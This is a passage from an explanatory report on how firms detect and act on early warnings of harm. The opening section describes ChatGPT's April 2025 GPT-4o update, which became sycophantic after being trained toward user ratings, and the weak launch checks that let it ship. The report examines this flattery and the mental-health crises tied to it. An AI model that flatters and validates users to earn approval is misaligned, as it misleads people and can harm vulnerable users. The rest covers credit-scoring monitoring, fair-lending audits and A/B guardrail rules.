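The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one at w = 0.1 (0.69 to 0.54) but lower at w = 0.5 (0.65 to 0.70). The two are equal at w = 0.4, so a team could raise the weight several times without seeing much difference, and then one more small increase could make the system favor flattery.

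OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it. Its safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

That A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result on that measure showed that the training had worked, but not whether the answers were any better.

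OpenAI also has experts talk with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed that impression against good results on nearly everything they could measure, and launched the model. OpenAI later wrote that launching was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

### Two accounts of what the testers said

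OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

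Both accounts could be accurate if the team talked about sycophancy on Slack but the formal test reports mentioned only tone. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The difference still affects how we judge the decision, because a manager who overrules a vague feeling is easier to excuse than one who overrules a team that has identified the fault.

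The newspaper, citing four employees, also reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company's own account mentions "usage patterns" among its test measures, but it describes the decision as a response to users who liked the model. If the return rate weighed heavily in the decision, OpenAI had the same difficulty as Facebook in 2018, because the behavior that worried its staff may have been one reason people came back.

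### A quick rollback to another flattering version

The testers' warning came before any public sign of trouble, but the flattery was easy to see in a single answer, and users noticed it within a day of the full release. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model gets with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

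Harm that builds up over weeks of conversation is much harder to see, and OpenAI had already received signs of it. In March, people had written to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders, saying that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behavior "on our radar", but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

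The rollback did not remove this problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. That version stayed the default for months, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep its gains in math, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases suggest that the version OpenAI withdrew after a few days was only a small part of the problem, though they cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse.

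In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed over 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This could be because lonely people use chatbots more, but the finding should have made OpenAI wary of treating more use as a sign of success.

The study, published in March 2025, also led safety researchers to suggest nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe cases had appeared. Their criticism of the study may have been sound, but a reminder that users can dismiss with one click needs less evidence than a riskier change would. OpenAI could have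 shown it to a random half of heavy users to find out whether it helped.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account a few days later, it promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give expert testers more say, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of updates.

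OpenAI's promises about tests are the easiest to check, because the company publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with its major models. The card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, included a sycophancy test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and the company created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. On difficult cases of emotional reliance, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 50 to 97 percent, according to The Decoder. The company repeated these kinds of tests for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025).

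By August 2026, the tests had become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user reacts to what the model writes. This format is well suited to detecting harms that develop gradually. However, the card's safety, health and factual accuracy sections give no score for sycophancy, and the conversation tests count only answers that break OpenAI's policies, so a model could pass them all and still praise users' bad business ideas.

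The same card records a decision similar to the one in April 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in the simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on real users, so it launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

This decision is easier to defend than the earlier one because the online test checked for the harmful answers themselves, whereas the 2025 test had mainly shown that people liked the model. But an online test, like a sample of hateful posts, has to be very large to detect a small rise in a rare harm, and the card does not give the size of this one. OpenAI did at least keep its promise to be open about limitations by publishing the bad result.

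It is harder to tell whether expert testers now have more influence. The safety section of the 2026 card contains only scores and doesn't report what people thought after spending time with the model. Pressure to increase usage has continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

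### How much a tester's hunch is worth

Facebook's employees suspected a problem with the reaction weights about two years before anyone confirmed it with data. OpenAI's testers noticed a change in ChatGPT that no launch test covered. People can catch such problems because they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Someone who has read thousands of a chatbot's answers will notice when it starts calling ordinary questions brilliant, even if nobody asked her to check for flattery.

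A tester's judgement that a version feels slightly off is hard to weigh against a metric. A manager can estimate the value of bringing 1 percent more people back each day, but she can't tell how serious the tester's concern is. Testers may also simply dislike change. After GPT-5 was released, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, so a strong reaction to a new tone does not show that the tone is harmful.

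A team can often turn a hunch into a measurement quickly. OpenAI's testers could have written 100 bad business plans, given them to the old and new models, and had colleagues mark which answers were too kind, without telling them which model wrote each one. If 30 of the old model's answers and 60 of the new model's were too kind, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. Managers would then have had two numbers to compare. The test would have taken perhaps a day or two, and OpenAI could have reused it for every later update.

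Facebook's staff tested several of their suspicions with data. They tested Peretti's complaint within months, in the November 2018 memo, and their suspicions about angry reactions in the 2019 analyses. Better evidence persuaded the company to adopt some fixes, but it did not settle how much engagement Facebook should give up for a less angry feed.

Nobody outside the two companies knows how often such warnings are wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its post-mortem, and it hasn't said how many of the others its testers also disliked. Their unease about the April version was a strong signal if they objected only to that one, but very weak evidence if they objected to all five. To measure how often testers are wrong, a company would have to get their written verdict on every version before they see the A/B results, and keep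 those verdicts even when the version turns out fine.

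## Credit scoring: early missed payments and fairness tests

Whether a borrower repaid a loan is less open to dispute than whether a chatbot's answer is too flattering. But the lender may wait years to find out, and in the meantime it keeps making loans with the same scoring model.

### How a lender builds a score

A lender starts with records of past borrowers and labels each one good or bad. It might count borrowers as bad if they fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months. A statistical model then estimates how strongly the facts known on the day of application, such as missed payments on other debts, predict a bad result. For each new applicant, the model gives the odds of a good result, which a formula like this invented one turns into points:

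score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

A score of 600 means the odds are 30 to 1 against an applicant becoming a bad borrower, which is a 1 in 31 chance (3.2 percent). Every 20 points above that double the odds, so an applicant with 620 points has a 1 in 61 chance (1.6 percent). The lender chooses a minimum score and usually charges people just above it more than people far above it.

A model finished in January 2026 can learn only from loans made by January 2024, because the lender doesn't yet have 24 months of repayment records for later loans. The lender can't fully check the first loans it makes with the model until January 2028, four years after the last loans the model learned from.

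### Signs in the first few months

The earliest warning sign for lenders is the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. Few people lose their jobs in the month after they take out a loan, so a missed first payment often points to fraud, a false statement of income or a loan the borrower could never afford.

Slightly later, the lender can calculate the share of each vintage (all loans made in the same period) that is at least 30 days late after three months. Suppose the figure is 2 percent for January loans and 3 percent for April loans. The lender knows this by the end of July, about three months before it has to write off the April loans that have just become 30 days late. Chance could easily explain the difference if each vintage has 1,000 loans, but with 10,000 in each, the difference is more than four times its standard error.

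Roll rates show what happens to borrowers once they are late. A roll rate is the share of the money owed at one stage of lateness that moves to the next stage within a month. Suppose 2 percent of up-to-date balances become 30 days late, 40 percent of those reach 60 days, 70 percent of those reach 90 days, and 85 percent of those reach 120 days, when the lender writes them off. The share of up-to-date balances that ends in a write-off is

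0.02 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.48 percent

If the second rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, the result rises to 0.60 percent, and the lender can forecast about two months ahead that write-offs will rise by a quarter. But roll rates also depend on how the lender treats late borrowers. If it resets their accounts to "up to date" after a token payment, the rates improve even though borrowers are no better able to pay. US bank supervisors limit how often banks may do this.

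The population stability index can give a warning before anyone has missed a payment. It compares today's applicants with those the lender had when it built the model:

index = the sum, over all score bands, of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is a band's original share of applicants and a is its share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

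Suppose the low, middle and high bands once held 20, 50 and 30 percent of applicants and now hold 30, 50 and 20 percent. The index is about 0.08, which most lenders would consider stable. But if the bands have default rates of 10, 4 and 1 percent and the lender approves everyone, its overall default rate rises from 4.3 to 5.2 percent. The index would also be 0.08 if the shares had shifted the other way, making the applicants safer.

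A more serious weakness is that the index measures who applies but not how they repay. If defaults double in every score band but the mix of scores stays the same, the index is zero. A lender needs the early payment measures to notice the rise in defaults.

### How growth hides bad loans

Managers often divide this year's losses by this year's lending. That ratio can look healthy for years at a fast-growing lender, because the losses come from loans it made in earlier years, when it lent less. In this invented example, every loan lasts one year, and losses appear the year after the lender makes the loan.

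| Year | Lending | Losses on last year's loans | Losses as a share of current lending | Eventual loss rate of this year's loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | 4% |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 6% |
| 4 | 500 | 30 | 6% | not yet known |

Each vintage is worse than the one before, but the ratio stays at 2 percent until growth stops and then triples. A manager who followed the vintages separately would see the loss rate rise from 4 to 5 percent in year 3, a year before the ratio moved. Missed payments could give an earlier warning. If the share of loans 30 days late after three months is usually half the eventual loss rate, that share would rise from 2 to 2.5 percent during year 2.

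The ratio also makes faster growth look like a solution. If the lender had lent 1,500 in year 4, its losses would again have been 2 percent of lending, and the next year's problem would have been three times as large.

### Early defaults on US subprime mortgages

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. In the early 2000s, US lenders sold most of these loans to banks, which bundled them into securities for investors. The sales contracts commonly let the bank return a loan if the borrower missed one of the first few payments, so an early default cost the lender cash within months and someone at the company had to deal with it.

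*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), from the US government's investigation of the crash, shows that by the summer of 2006 borrowers had defaulted on 1.5 percent of mortgages less than a year old, compared with a peak of 1.0 percent around the 2000 downturn. That share reached 2.5 percent in late 2007. In early 2007, the share of borrowers who never made a payment rose above 1.5 percent.

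New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, had warnings well before that. According to the commission, its quality assurance staff reported in June 2004 that a quarter of the loans they had audited from late 2003 had severe underwriting errors. A senior executive recommended removing these results from the tools that tracked loan performance, and the company dissolved the quality assurance department in 2005. The internal audit department then rated the lending operation unsatisfactory in seven of nine reviews, and the head of that operation cut the auditors' budget.

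Like the growing lender in the example, New Century was expanding quickly, and its lending roughly quadrupled between 2002 and 2006. In February 2007 it announced that it had set aside too little money for returned loans, and in April it filed for bankruptcy. The audit results came almost three years before the collapse, and people in the company clearly saw them as a warning, because they made an effort to get rid of them.

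Others acted on the signs, mainly to protect themselves. Buyers returned bad loans and cut off credit to the lenders that had made them. The commission recounts that Goldman Sachs executives decided in December 2006 to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages after a run of losses, though the bank kept selling mortgage securities to clients. The British bank HSBC, which had bought large numbers of US mortgages from other lenders, announced unexpectedly high losses in February 2007. Bank regulators issued their joint statement on subprime lending in June 2007, after many of the lenders had failed.

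The signal from early defaults came late in this case because house prices had been rising. A borrower who could not afford the payments could sell the house or take out a bigger mortgage, so the lender got its money back. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, adjusted for house prices and for the characteristics of loans and borrowers, and found that the quality of new loans had declined for six years in a row before the crisis. They argue that people could have detected this long before the crash. But the adjusted figures come from a later analysis, and lenders did not have them on their dashboards in 2004. To make the same adjustment at the time, an analyst would have had to ask how the loans would perform if house prices stopped rising.

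### When the same score meant a riskier borrower

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Lenders could sell the loans above 620 more easily. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, and if anything those with 621 should default slightly less often. But among loans for which the borrower had provided little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

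Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the explanation that selling loans caused the lax checks. They argue that lenders had adopted 620 as a dividing line because the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised extra care below it, so lenders would have checked people above the line less carefully even if they kept the loans. In both accounts, lenders checked less above the line, and this led to more defaults.

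A lender could have looked for such a jump in its own records about a year after making the loans. It only had to expect that borrowers with better scores would not default more often, and it needed no theory about securities. The research first circulated in 2008, too late to serve as a warning.

*The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) shows how scoring models were affected as lenders sold more of their mortgages to investors. Those investors saw a few facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. A loan officer could learn much more by talking to the applicant, such as whether their job was secure. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set interest rates using only the facts investors would see.

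An invented example shows why a model then fails. Suppose that, among applicants with a score of 620, 80 percent have secure jobs and a default rate of 5 percent, while the other 20 percent have insecure jobs and a default rate of 25 percent. While loan officers ask about jobs and turn the second group away, the records show that a score of 620 goes with 5 percent defaults. When they stop asking, the rate becomes

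0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 25 = 9 percent

The model still forecasts 5 percent, and the stability index remains at zero because the scores have not changed. Rajan and colleagues found this kind of error in real data. They fitted a model to loans from a period when lenders sold few of them, and it systematically underestimated defaults in the later boom, especially for borrowers about whom the unreported information mattered most. As Goodhart's law would predict, the score became less informative once lenders aimed to make loans that scored well.

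The usual early measures would have helped here, because people with insecure jobs start missing payments before the lender writes off their loans. A lender could have spotted the problem even sooner by recording how often its staff verified an applicant's income or job, because it would have seen the checks disappearing before it made the bad loans.

### What approval rates can reveal

Missed payments reveal nothing about good applicants whom the lender turned down. For them, the first available figure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by that of the most approved group. If a lender approves 42 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio is

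42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

A lender can calculate this ratio as soon as it has made its decisions, or before it launches a model, by running the model on past applicants. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to look more closely, and some lenders use a stricter limit of 0.90.

The ratio of approval rates is less sensitive to disparities when a lender approves nearly everyone. If a lender approves 90 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, the ratio is 0.95, which looks fine, although the first group is twice as likely to be turned down. For loans other than mortgages, lenders usually have to estimate race from names and addresses, which adds error.

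A low ratio does not prove that a lender has treated anyone unfairly, because the groups may differ in income or debts. Lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Under the traditional test for disparate impact, a rule that serves a real business need can still be illegal if another rule would serve that need about as well and harm the group less. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for a less harmful model that works about as well.

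### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart is an online platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan from its partner banks and investors, and at what rate. Besides the usual credit data, it considers applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged more to borrowers who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students than to otherwise similar borrowers who had attended other colleges. Upstart disputed this.

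The company nevertheless stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also put colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial minority in a separate group, and began comparing each college with others in its group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average in the minority group and $50,000 in the other. The model then treats a minority-group college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10 percent above their group's average.

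In December 2020, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model with two firms of statisticians. Upstart already had some similar obligations under conditions the CFPB set in 2020, which included reporting how its customers and its model's performance changed over time, testing accuracy and adverse impact by group, and researching less discriminatory models.

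Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found no evidence that any single input to the model was a proxy for sex, and an earlier report had reached the same conclusion about race and national origin. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The tests could miss a proxy for race that a machine learning model creates by combining several inputs that are harmless on their own.

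The approval ratios were less reassuring. For Black applicants, the ratio was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Relman Colfax explained in an earlier report that these comparisons were intentionally not adjusted for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate way to measure it may have an alternative that excludes fewer people.

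To find one, the team trained many versions of the model with different combinations of inputs and different settings. For each version, it measured the error in predicting repayments and the gaps between groups. It ruled out any version that created a significant new gap for another group. Two candidates stood out, and these are their estimated effects compared with Upstart's model:

| Effect | Model 2 | Model 4 |
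|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's own model. The lower expected profit is possible because the error measure also covers early repayment, which costs investors future interest.

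The profit figures assume that Upstart's model is exactly right about every applicant, which it isn't. On older loans, all three models overestimated defaults, and Model 4 did so the least. The true cost of switching could therefore be lower, but nobody can calculate it from Upstart's records, which cover only approved borrowers' repayments. If an earlier version rejected an applicant who would have repaid, that mistake is missing from the data used to train and test later versions.

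### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the model being examined before the study ended. The firm therefore recommended a rule for future updates, but the two sides could not agree on it.

The rule relies on the fact that a model's measured accuracy depends on which loans happen to be in the test. Relman Colfax estimated that the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points, so a fairer model with an error up to 10 points higher would count as good enough. Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Upstart instead measured the difference between two models on the same loans.

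The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the existing model's errors on five batches of loans are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 points, and a fairer model's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model's error averages 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the fairer model, at 105, counts as comparable under the monitor's rule. But the fairer model's error is 5 points higher on every batch, so Upstart can be confident that the difference is real.

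Upstart's method is better for finding which model is more accurate. The variation between batches is weak evidence of whether 5 points matter, and the monitor's margin depends on how much testing a company does. By the monitor's own calculation, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5 if the monitor used 15 batches, as Upstart does. A company could then avoid having to adopt a fairer model just by testing more.

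Relman Colfax has the better argument about small differences between models, which can be real and still too small to affect the business. In one experiment, the team trained a standard model and a fairer one on borrowers from before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same years. On loans from early 2019, only months later, its error was just 0.4 points higher, and it did better than the standard model on two of five batches.

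That experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and a single quarter of later loans. The team also used data from the test period to decide which inputs to remove, which may have helped the fairer model. The results still give lenders a good reason to check whether a small gain in accuracy lasts before using it to justify turning more people away.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes a more practical standard that some lenders use. If a lender would tolerate a 5 percent loss of accuracy in an existing model before rebuilding it, the lender accepts the same loss in exchange for a fairer model. Upstart answered that this might suit a bank, but its own business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. In a joint statement, it said the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably.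 Upstart offered its own method of finding fairer models, but the monitor did not validate it.

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. But, citing operating costs, it planned to use its newer search method to reduce approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax warned that if a fairer model must be exactly as accurate as the old one, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt one. The old model has an advantage in that comparison because its developers tuned it for accuracy.

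### Apple Card: an alarm that the statistics did not confirm

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. On November 7, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Many people replied, including a co-founder of Apple who had also received a much higher limit than his wife. Goldman Sachs reviewed both cases and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

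For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New York, from the card's launch to the first complaints. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the regulator found no evidence of intentional discrimination or illegal disparate impact.

The couples who complained generally shared their money but not their credit histories. One spouse might have a mortgage and several cards in his name, while the other had a single card. Apple Card did not let customers add a spouse to an account, so each had to apply alone, which made these differences unusually visible. Customer service staff could not explain the results, and the bank made people wait six months before they could appeal.

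The complaints were probably a false alarm about illegal discrimination, but they did reveal a badly managed launch. The bank dropped the six-month wait almost immediately. It could easily have foreseen that husbands and wives would compare their credit limits, and a trial with a few hundred couples would have shown how often those limits differed and whether staff could explain why.

The investigation answered a narrower question than the one in Upstart's case, because it compared people with similar credit records. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of applicants with long credit histories and 30 percent of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If 60 percent of men but only 30 percent of women have long histories, the approval rates are

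men: 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 30 = 60 percent

women: 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 30 = 45 percent

A comparison of similar applicants shows no difference, yet the adverse impact ratio is 0.75. The lender might be able to judge people with short credit histories better, for example by looking at how regularly they pay rent. The regulator cautioned that its findings did not mean access to credit was equal, and called for stronger and more modern rules on credit scoring.

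### US and EU rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is the main US law against discrimination in lending. From 1977, its implementing regulation recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test that April. The agency argued that the act, unlike some other civil rights laws, contains no language about effects, and that the original regulation had relied only on congressional reports. Those reports did say that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices.

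The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the Supreme Court has held that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. But for credit cards and personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, federal lending rules no longer give companies the same legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model, though state laws may.

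Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Fair housing groups and two companies filed the first in May 2026. One of the companies, BLDS, had worked on monitoring Upstart. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

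In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies also issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes and monitor whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less reliable, even if they bought it from another company. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

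The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time, including 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Relman Colfax had cited those instructions to support its search for alternatives, because they described replacing an input with one that predicts repayment about as well but has a less discriminatory result.

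European Union law covers unintended discrimination. Directives on race and sex prohibit neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must also regularly compare predicted with actual default rates.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias, keep records and monitor the systems in use. The act originally scheduled these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

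A revised directive on consumer credit, which applies from November 20, 2026, covers many pay-later loans as well as ordinary ones. If a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness by automated processing, that person can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they approve an applicant with a low limit, as happened to the women whose husbands complained about Apple Card.

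## How firms decided whether to act on a warning

A US lender must give applicants a reason for refusing them credit, but a product team that launches a change despite a bad sign usually has to convince only its colleagues. It does this at a launch review, where the company looks at the test results and decides whether to release the change to everyone. The outcome can depend on whether critics must prove the change is harmful or the team must prove it is safe.

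### "No harm found" and "harm shown to be small"

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's launch rule. At least one success metric must improve, no guardrail metric may fall by more than a set margin, and none of these metrics may show a statistically significant decline. In the paper's example, a team hopes to increase the minutes people spend listening to music. The team uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case people listen to more music only by giving up podcasts, and also checks whether the app crashes for more users.

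Looking for a significant decline and testing a guardrail sound like the same thing, but they start from opposite assumptions. The first treats a change as harmless until the data show otherwise. The second, called a non-inferiority test, treats it as too harmful until the data show that any loss is smaller than the margin. With commonly used error rates, the two rules are

no significant harm: launch if estimate + 1.96 × standard error > 0

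non-inferiority: launch if estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The estimate is the measured effect on the metric, and a negative number means harm. In this invented example, the company will accept a loss of up to 1 percent, and the two rules lead to different decisions on each change.

| | Change A, small test | Change B, large test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Standard error | 0.6 points | 0.05 points |
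| 95 percent confidence interval | −2.0% to +0.4% | −0.3% to −0.1% |
| No significant harm | launch | block |
| Non-inferiority, 1 percent margin | block | launch |

Under the first rule, a team launches a change that may well lower the metric by more than 1 percent and blocks one that almost certainly lowers it by less than 0.3 percent. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neutral Is Not Free* that a change passes this rule most easily when the team has little data. They work at Meta and say most testing platforms still use the rule for changes that aren't meant to move any metric, such as software upgrades.

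Teams have a practical reason to avoid the stricter test. The number of users it needs grows with the square of the precision. If a team is looking for a gain of 2 percent but will accept a loss of only 0.5 percent, the guardrail needs about 16 times as many users as the success metric. Alcain and colleagues say that teams often give up on non-inferiority tests for this reason, and they propose a measure that works with whatever data the team has:

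expected loss = chance that the effect is harmful × average size of the harm if it is

If the company knows nothing else about the two changes, the expected loss is 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83 percent for A and 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20 percent for B. The paper's limits block a launch if the expected loss is above 1 percent and send it to reviewers if the loss is between 0.3 and 1 percent, so A would go to review and B would launch. The limits match an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments because the researchers chose them to match. When the researchers predicted each decision from the other 16, they got one of the three blocked launches wrong.

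A limit on how much each launch can lower a metric also does little to stop small losses from adding up. Twenty launches that each lower the metric by 0.5 percent lower it by about 9.5 percent together. Alcain and colleagues add that a team can keep trying new versions until one passes by luck.

The travel site Airbnb built its guardrails to stop one team from improving its own numbers at another team's expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks. The first flags a change if the estimated fall in a metric exceeds a threshold. The second requires the test to be reasonably precise, for example with a standard error below 0.8 times the threshold. The third flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. The affected teams then discuss the flagged changes.

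The first check is fairly lenient, because a change whose true harm exactly equals the threshold has an even chance of passing. Airbnb could raise the threshold for tests with few users. This keeps small tests from running too long, but it allows more harm to each person in them.

Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them. The other 20 may have been false alarms or losses that the company knowingly accepted, and the published count does not separate the two.

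### The price of stopping at every alarm

A team that checks enough metrics will often find one that looks bad. If eight independent metrics each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless change sets off at least one alarm 34 percent of the time. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, also warns that every additional guardrail is another chance to block a good change. Suppose a company has ten guardrails, and a harmless change passes each one 80 percent of the time. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is

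0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

For 80 percent of harmless changes to pass every guardrail, each guardrail must pass about 98 percent of them, which requires a little over twice as many users in each test. A company that adds guardrails without enlarging its tests will therefore reject most of its good ideas, and its teams will soon look for ways around the guardrails.

The harm from blocking a launch depends on what the company blocks. Schultzberg cites an estimate, based on nearly 5,000 effects from tests on the Optimizely platform, that about 70 percent of tested effects are zero. Users lose nothing when a company blocks a feature that has no effect, but delaying a reliability upgrade can hurt them, and the upgrade may look just as neutral in a test.

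Spotify's experience suggests that a company can be strict and still run many tests. Its *Beyond Winning* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in one year. In the parts of the company that run most of its experiments, about 12 percent of experiments produce a winner and about 64 percent produce something useful, which includes detecting harm. Spotify counts a neutral result as useful only if the test had enough data on every metric.

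*42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) attributes the rollbacks to guardrails. But the post promotes the testing platform that Spotify sells, and its 42 percent also includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful launches the guardrails prevented.

Some companies respond differently to moderate and severe warnings. *AgentX* (2026) describes an AI system that evaluates experiments on an industrial recommender. The system blocks changes that severely damage a guardrail and sends those that cause moderate damage to human reviewers, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough. Exceptions save useful changes, but they are risky when the harm itself produces the gain. For example, the Bing bug that made search results worse also raised revenue, which would have counted in favor of an exception.

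### What the trials disclosed about research at Meta

A launch rule works only if the company has measured the harm and the result reaches the person who decides. Lawsuits over young users have produced evidence that, at Meta, harm could go unmeasured and results could fail to reach that person.

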